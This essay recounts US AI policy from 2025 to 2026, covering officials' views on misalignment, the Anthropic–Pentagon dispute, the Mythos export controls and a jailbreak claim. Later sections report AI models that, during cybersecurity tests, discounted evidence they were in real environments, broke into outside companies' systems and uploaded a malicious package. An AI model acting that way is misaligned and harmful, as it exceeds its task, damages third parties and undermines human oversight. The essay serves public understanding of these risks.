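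OpenAI's agents still need human help with many research tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 they finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

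In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained that people set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably lag behind the growth in code and experiments. But it planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

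Google DeepMind at first gave Sacks better support. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though he may have been using the term loosely to mean any help that AI gives its developers, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks.

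Only some of Sacks's factual claims still hold. He was right that no company had achieved a runaway take-off and that the leading companies were close competitors, and both were still true of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November 2026. His claim that events were moving in the opposite direction from self-improvement is no longer true, because AI now does a measurable share of the work of improving AI. He also said that people direct AI. They still make the large decisions, but they direct less of the daily work each month. When AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in mid-2026, the agents had worked out for themselves how to do their tasks, although people had set them.

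In 2025, Sacks disputed the speed of AI progress and the honesty of those who warned about it, but he hardly discussed whether models follow their developers' intentions. Saying that he did not believe in misalignment therefore describes his position poorly. His factual claims were specific and he admitted they could change, so new measurements could in principle change his mind, though his suspicion of the people who do the measuring makes that less likely.

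### The Action Plan's safety passages

Sacks had also signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which takes the problem more seriously. It was published on 23 July, 17 days before the August post. Most of it is about growth, energy, exports and competition with China, but one of its headings is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs".

Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even if it behaves badly, and robustness is the ability to work properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The section begins by acknowledging, as an AI safety researcher might, that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which can make it "hard to predict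 the behavior of any specific AI system". Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the passage at length.

The plan's case for studying the three subjects was practical. Armed forces and intelligence agencies cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict, so understanding AI better would let them use it more. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, the plan proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan also called for them to have priority in the next national strategy for AI research.

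Another section, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", called for NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. A third passage, under foreign policy and security, said the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and that the government should be at the forefront of evaluating them. Its examples were cyberattacks and weapons such as biological and chemical ones, so it dealt mainly with misuse.

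In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) put that passage first among the parts he welcomed, but added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from a think tank that usually favours light regulation, listed interpretability and model behaviour among the "high-stakes gaps" in the plan. This is a little unfair, since the plan has a section on that subject. The better complaint is that the plan recommended research without providing money for it, and contained no requests or requirements for the companies whose systems it described as poorly understood. Insurance Journal objected that the plan ignored how much harder the problem would become with AGI or superintelligence.

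The passages show that the government's stated position in July 2025 included the technical core of the misalignment problem. They don't show whether Sacks or Kratsios personally worried about it, since leaders put their names to long documents written by their staff. Kratsios's public remarks suggested that he did not. He complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But that is a criticism of how diplomats talk about AI, and it is compatible with funding research on control. The 2025 record supports calling Kratsios an opponent of global AI regulation, but not claiming that he thought models were under full control.

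### Vance on *AI 2027*

Vance gave the clearest sign of worry at the top of the administration three months after Paris. In May 2025 he spoke to Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, for the New York Times' *Interesting Times*. They spent most of the hour on immigration, the courts and trade, and a few minutes near the end on what worried him about AI.

Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* shortly before, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). In the scenario, an American company uses AI agents to automate its programming and then its research, and progress accelerates until the systems are better than people at nearly everything. The company's safety staff find signs that the latest model has been deceiving them about its aims. A Chinese rival is close behind, and the company and the government have to decide whether to slow down. In one ending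 they keep racing and the AI eventually kills almost everybody, while in the other they stop long enough to build systems whose reasoning they can follow.

Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario and was worried about these things. His more immediate concerns were social, such as young people forming attachments to chatbots, and he thought fears about jobs were exaggerated. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI. He also doubted that Washington could provide moral leadership on AI and hoped that the new pope, Leo XIV, would.

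Vance treated Douthat's question as a hard one because of China. It would have been easy if he had considered loss of control impossible. A better measurement of self-improvement might change Sacks's mind, but Vance would want some assurance that Beijing would stop too. Stronger evidence of danger could even make the problem feel worse to him if he believed China would go ahead regardless.

The claim that officials do not believe in misalignment is wrong as a description of what Vance said in May 2025, and the "anti-safety" label his Paris speech earned him fits only part of his public position that year. But his May remarks should not be given too much weight. They took up a few minutes of conversation, in answer to a hypothetical question from a friendly interviewer, and the administration did not begin work on a pause afterwards.

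### Krishnan and Ball

Sriram Krishnan and Dean Ball were senior White House policy advisers who had important roles in writing the Action Plan, but they had different views of where AI was heading.

Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, was close to Sacks's position. He wrote on X in 2025 that events had disproved the idea of AGI arriving soon. This was a stronger claim than Sacks's post, which left room for change, and stronger than the evidence supported. A modest new model can be evidence against a prediction of AGI that autumn, but it is weak evidence against a forecast for 2027 and almost no evidence against one for 2035. Krishnan's claim was also about timing. An official can think that AGI is decades away and still accept that today's models misbehave, as the plan Krishnan worked on suggests. He would probably deny that the problem is urgent, which can have much the same effect on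 policy as denying that it exists.

Ball is the hardest to place in either camp. Before he joined the White House in April 2025, he was a prominent critic of California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. But in October 2024 he co-wrote a Time article with Kokotajlo, who disagreed with him about how much to regulate AI. Both wanted frontier developers to tell the public what their newest systems could do, what goals they trained those systems to follow and why they believed them to be safe. They also wanted legal protection for employees who reported dangers.

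Each of those requests would make sense to someone who thinks companies may misjudge their own models. Ball objected to particular laws and to regulating too early, but he was willing to work publicly with the person who wrote the scenario that worried Vance. He left the White House in August 2025, the same month Sacks declared the doomers wrong. With his departure, the administration lost an adviser who knew the other side's arguments well.

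## January to June 2026: the Pentagon dispute, Mythos and the return of model testing

In March 2026, seven months after he left the White House, Ball joined a brief asking a federal appeals court to side with Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and their contract negotiation had ended with Trump ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Less than two months later, some agencies were starting to use its newest model.

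### The "supply chain risk" dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

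In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, over the winter. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "failure modes".

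This was partly a modest, practical argument about misalignment, because a model that gathers data nobody asked for is doing something its users did not intend. But Amodei also had a political objection, which would apply even if Claude worked perfectly. In a January essay he called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and he thought existing law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Because he presented both objections together, officials could treat the technical one as political too.

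Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already ordered his department on 9 January to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

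Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told all agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", the movement Sacks had blamed in November for public distrust of AI. Bessent announced on 2 March that the Treasury was dropping Claude as well.

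In 2010, Congress wrote the law Hegseth relied on because it feared that adversaries would sabotage military computer systems through their suppliers. Michael supplied the justification for using it against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that the risk had grown when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

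In his memo, Michael came close to the case that AI safety researchers make, accepting that a frontier model is a black box and might contain hidden biases. But he was worried about the company, whereas researchers worry about the model itself. His remedy was to change supplier, which would not fix a fault shared by all suppliers' models. The government's lawyers later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

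Two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, as Fortune (2026) reported. In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, denied it a fair hearing and misused the 2010 law. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter, shut down or even see into a model once the military had installed it. Lin also cited an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here" about the contract. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government would probably appeal.

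The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a 2018 law, and challenges to that designation go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as open in mid-November.

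Katsas's version of the fear is more plausible than Michael's, because a developer does decide, through training, what a model will refuse to do. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and nobody suspected malice. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

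That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it does not explain why the federal housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

Hostility to Anthropic and impatience with its safety claims reinforced each other throughout. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. Amodei was not neutral, but Lin's finding of retaliation supports part of what he wrote. The dispute is poor evidence of what officials believed about safety. In a private meeting, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, and three days later he publicly accused it of "duplicity".

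### Mythos reaches Washington

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, a programme to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos was unusually fast at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Such a model could let attackers break in through flaws that nobody else knows about, unless defenders use it first to find and repair them. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to about 50 companies.

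Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting outsiders use Mythos. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office began setting up rules for agencies to use the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, began deploying it. NASA, which had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services after Trump's February order, also began deploying it.

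The result was a contradictory policy. Platformer described one set of officials phasing out Anthropic's models while another worked to give agencies more access to them, and government lawyers were still defending the designation in court. Trump also softened, telling CNBC that Anthropic was "shaping up", as Goldman noted.

Mythos affected security officials in a way that years of warnings had not, probably because they could check its findings themselves. The NSA was using it to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products, and an engineer can test whether a flaw it finds is real without trusting Anthropic. This avoided the suspicion of regulatory capture that Vance and Sacks had voiced in 2025, because a working exploit is equally dangerous whether or not the company that found it wants regulation.

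Officials could not treat Mythos as one company's problem for long. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities and Chinese developers were racing to catch up, according to Axios. The White House's cyber office was drafting rules for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. It mainly cited security, but it also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve both those companies and the government. Anthropic denied that it lacked the capacity. Officials feared what Mythos could do, but they also wanted reliable access to it.

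Hassett was the most vocal of the economic officials. In the 6 May interview in which he compared testing with drug approval, he said he and his colleagues were working "almost full-time" on a system for checking such models. Trump's June order gave much of the work to Bessent's department, three months after Bessent had announced that it was dropping Claude.

Sacks was no longer in charge of AI policy by then. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of commentary, quotes Tina Nguyen of The Verge, who thought he had been "pushed out" in March and listed his departure, Mythos and new regulation abroad as the three causes of the change. He may instead have used up his 130 days. He left before Anthropic announced Mythos, so we can't know how he would have advised Trump about it from inside the White House. His absence probably made the change easier, because he had been the strongest internal opponent of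 such measures.

### The May testing agreements

On 5 May, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-release testing, post-release assessments and joint research. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so the government now had a way to get access to the newest models of five large American developers.

The centre had changed directors shortly before. Collin Burns, who had worked on Anthropic's technical staff, lost the job after a few days, and unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about his appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him at the end of April. The officials objected to the procedure, but Burns's past work at Anthropic probably also counted against him.

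The developers had their own reasons to cooperate. People at the leading companies told Axios that they wanted defenders to have the new tools quickly, and that working with the government would help them avoid "more draconian steps". If companies signed agreements for fear of something worse, those agreements were voluntary only in a limited sense.

Outside experts were also wary. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that she feared evaluations would become "another political tool" for the administration. Rob van der Veer, an AI security specialist, supported testing but warned that models would remain fragile no matter how much testing they underwent, and that engineers should design systems on the assumption that the model inside can fail. Van der Veer was talking about security, but many researchers think about misalignment the same way.

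Hassett's drug comparison came a day after the agreements. A drug company has to show that its product is safe for people who take it as directed, not only that criminals would struggle to abuse it. If the administration had followed the comparison literally, an AI developer would have had to show that its model behaves properly when nobody is misusing it, which is the question of misalignment. But Hassett was talking about hacking, and so was Trump in the order he signed four weeks later.

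### The order of 2 June

Trump nearly signed the AI executive order in May. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed the order. Lennett called the shelved draft "nearly identical" to the final text. If so, the main change was probably the length of the review, which Trump had thought too long at 90 days.

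The final version is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Trump opened it by praising himself for removing "bureaucratic constraints" on AI companies, then acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

Much of the order is about defending computers. Trump gave the Pentagon and civilian agencies 30 days to prioritise the security of their networks. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and distribute fixes. Officials also had to help organisations with small security budgets, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get good defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

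The section on testing applies to a "covered frontier model". Biden had set a computing threshold, but Trump relied on a classified set of tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the NSA decides how well a model must score to be covered. A model that is highly capable in other areas but weak at hacking would therefore not be covered.

Officials had 60 days to design the scheme with developers. A company may ask the government whether its model is covered. It may then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. That limited release can come well before a public one. A company could offer two days of access and still be within the order. Trump did not say what would happen if the testers found something alarming, though he specified that the section authorises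 no mandatory licensing.

Trump named attacks on American computer systems, the theft of American technology by adversaries, and crime as dangers. He told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". The order does not mention misalignment under any name. Unlike Biden's order, it leaves out models that might evade human control. It also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, though CAISI had orders to test for both. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, wrote that the order would guard against "potential rogue AI actors", but every wrongdoer in the order is a person or a foreign adversary, and it has no provision for an AI agent that breaks into a computer without being told to.

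The tests could still turn up something relevant, because skill at hacking is one of the capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control. Officials who measure it are watching one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues described. They would learn little about how likely a model is to hack unprompted, because these tests measure what a model can do when asked. CAISI's own agreements were broad enough to allow research on that question, but the order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department and NIST only a consulting role.

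### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order, the company received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

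Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Lutnick's secret letter raised fears that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

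Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) played down the discovery. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but the government published no evidence to contradict it.

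Anthropic also said it suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is misuse by a person, but it works only because the developer cannot get the model to follow its rules every time. The Action Plan had called for research on this weakness a year earlier, under the name of robustness. Lutnick treated the weakness as a fault in two products, but Anthropic warned that if officials applied the same standard to every developer, they would halt nearly all new releases of frontier models.

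His legal basis was new. The Commerce Department fairly often uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but it had never written one this broad. Lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis. But they pointed out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

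Critics said that Trump had broken his promise within two weeks. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute called the vetting scheme "not voluntary at all" and thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (reproduced in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). Strictly speaking, Lutnick did not violate the order, because Trump had written only that the section on testing creates no licensing power, and had left every department's existing powers intact. But a company that read the order on 2 June would have concluded that it could release a model without permission, which Anthropic could not do ten days later.

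On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 blocked. The same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, 18 days after imposing them, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

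Technology investors and executives had given heavily to Trump's campaign in the hope that he would not regulate AI. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June, executives at frontier companies were saying his improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. They complained mainly that the controls were unpredictable. Under Biden's order, a company knew what it had to report and could release its model on schedule, but now it might have to withdraw a model on a Friday evening for reasons that officials would not publish. Paul Lekas, who represents software companies, asked for a "formal process" in place of one-off licences. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that companies were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them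 too.

Saif Khan, who had advised Biden's administration on technology, said the confusion arose because officials had earlier dismissed the risks. They had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts they needed, he said, and so ended up with an "almost vibes-based system". Khan had an interest in making Biden look good, but the dates support him. The testing scheme was not due until August, so on 12 June Lutnick had no agreed procedure for judging whether a jailbreak was serious.

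### Learning or leverage

On one reading of these months, officials learned from evidence. They had resisted warnings for more than a year, but within about a month of the Mythos announcement they were planning to test models before release. The change embarrassed them, because they had to seek help from a company they had just called a threat to the nation and revive an idea they had mocked when it was Biden's. Politicians rarely embarrass themselves for show, so their concern about hacking was very likely sincere.

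A less flattering reading is that Mythos gave officials both a cyber threat to deal with and a chance to gain leverage over companies. Platformer reported in May that critics already feared the administration would use control over releases to block "woke" models or to extract favours. Officials then helped choose which organisations could use new models first. They acted against Anthropic, which they were already fighting in court, without publishing their evidence. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, a purely technical judgement would have covered that model too.

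Leverage does not explain everything, though. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and still had to restrict GPT-5.6. Trump delayed his order because he thought the review was too long, an objection that someone seeking more power over companies would be unlikely to raise. Khan's account explains the uneven treatment at least as well as malice does, since frightened officials with few experts and no procedure will tend to act on the first complaint they hear. The old quarrel probably made them more willing to believe a complaint about Anthropic.

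There is good evidence that officials learned something, but they learned only that a frontier model could break into the software that governments, banks and hospitals depend on. That did not require them to reconsider whether a model might act against the wishes of the people running it, and nothing in the order or the reported reasons for Lutnick's letter suggests that they did. Vance had said in Paris that AI was dangerous in the wrong hands. Mythos convinced his colleagues that this danger had arrived, and they could act on it without accepting anything else the people they called doomers had been saying.

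## July to September 2026: AI break-ins, calls for a slowdown and the White House reply

On 30 July 2026, a month after Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models, the company began to disclose a series of break-ins by AI models. Each happened during a test that nobody had meant the model to leave. Trump's June order had not provided for break-ins of this kind.

### Break-ins during tests

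By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. In one case Mythos 5, which Lutnick had blocked in June, uploaded a malicious package to a public site where programmers download code.

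Other developers had similar accidents. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express (2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to a Reuters report of December 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) linked these incidents to the calls for a slowdown that many AI executives had made by the end of September.

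The models had wrongly been told that their surroundings were simulated, and an engineer's mistake had let them out. Anthropic nevertheless judged their behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. They should have stopped when they found that evidence, despite what they had been told.

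Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so they are evidence of bad judgement, not of a plan to escape. Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control: capability, access and propensity. The models clearly had some of the capability, people had accidentally given them the access, and they showed only a weak propensity. The incidents also fell well short of loss of control, because the developers could still stop and correct their models.

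Even so, the break-ins changed what officials had to argue against. In 2025 the dispute was mostly about forecasts, and Sacks could reply that they had not come true. The break-ins had already happened, and they had victims. Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". An AI agent breaking into a company by mistake was now a demonstrated risk, and an official could accept that without believing anything about superintelligence.

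The break-ins were also harder to dismiss as lobbying. A suspicious official might discount Anthropic's disclosures because the company wanted regulation, but that suspicion is difficult to apply to Meta. In September the Taiwanese news site NOWnews reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was working with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia to block regulation, and inventing a break-in would not help Meta do that.

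### The September warnings

In July, workers at leading AI companies were the first to call for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he supported pacing the technology's progress (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*).

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why on social media. He wrote that AI companies were gambling with ordinary people's lives and that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He blamed both Anthropic and OpenAI. He told the BBC that people inside the companies were frightened of what the next two years would bring.

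Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, stayed at the company but personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He judged the risk from current models to be low, and was worried about later, more capable systems. His estimate is an expert's guess that can't be checked against past cases, and it probably does little to persuade an official who wants demonstrated harm.

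On 12 September Amodei published a long essay on his website arguing that people could lose control of AI and that developers should slow down. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), he proposed independent oversight of how companies develop their models, regulation of the whole industry, and an international agreement. He also warned that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet within six months, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported. This forecast was bolder than Hubinger's and much easier to check.

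Amodei told a television interviewer that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He had been far more cautious a year earlier, when he answered Sacks's attack on Anthropic.

Two of Amodei's main rivals backed him within days. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI, and described two dangers in a statement on X. The first was that "we could lose control of the future to AI", which he called unacceptable. He wanted alignment and safety techniques to stay ahead of models' capabilities. The second was that one person or company might use a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everybody else. He thought avoiding both required "a narrow middle path".

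Sacks had dismissed the first danger Altman named, but the second resembles the dystopia of censorship that Sacks had described in August 2025. The statement was awkward for the White House because of both its content and its author. Officials could treat a warning from Anthropic as part of their quarrel with the company. That was harder to do with OpenAI, which had taken the Pentagon's business when Anthropic lost it, or with Musk, who had run Trump's cost-cutting team.

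### Trump, Vance and Sacks reply

On 13 September, while visiting his family's golf resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters that America was ahead in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. He said AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

He went much further the next day, writing on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. In the rest of the post, quoted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), Trump claimed that his administration had stopped "AI 'people'" from doing bad things, which he did not specify. He mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", alleged "a SICK conspiracy" against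 AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it. He also wrote: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

In another post that day, Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his first two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He predicted that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet. The conservative blogger sundance (2026) reproduced the post in *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation*.

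Vance was milder when reporters asked him about the warnings, also on 14 September. He said the administration was "concerned by" the issue but wanted to "regulate smartly", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and said it seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse", but did not explain what he suspected. He added that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules. In another answer, reported in PBS News' *Vance says Americans should not be scared of AI* (2026), he said he didn't think Americans should be scared of anything.

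Within a week Vance had also brought up Frankenstein. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called this a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans might copy as they looked beyond Trump, and advised readers not to believe it. Frankenstein's creature is a closer comparison to misalignment than Lafayette's sword, the one Vance had used in Paris, because the creature acts on its own and its maker cannot control it. But the novel is also about an irresponsible inventor, so a politician who distrusts technology companies can use it to attack the people who build AI without taking a view on how their models behave.

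Vance was uneasy about AI before the September warnings. On a Christian podcast at the start of that month, he said he sensed "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, reports that a burial ceremony for a retired AI model disturbed Vance and that he thought asking AI for marital advice was "kind of satanic". As in his 2025 interview with Douthat, he was most worried about AI's effect on its users.

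He had already moved close to Anthropic's position on autonomous killing. In May he had told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", which is nearly the limit that Amodei refused to drop in February.

Sacks, now an outside adviser, told CBS News in mid-September that fears of AI harming people were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He put the responsibility for safety on developers, and wrote on X that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without any regulatory framework.

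Trump still opposed new rules for AI when world leaders met at the UN General Assembly later in the month, and called for leaving it "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that he and his allies were "lonely" in this position and that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took a different one. Four days after Gold's article appeared, Trump announced a voluntary accord with six AI companies.

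### The split among Trump's advisers

The officials behind these statements disagreed. In May two senior White House officials had described three camps to Politico, one of which wanted lighter regulation to help American companies compete with China. According to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), they said that Sacks had phoned Trump and stopped the first version of the testing order at the last minute. Sacks had given up his White House post two months earlier but still had influence. Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave by June, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a team "taking shape on the fly".

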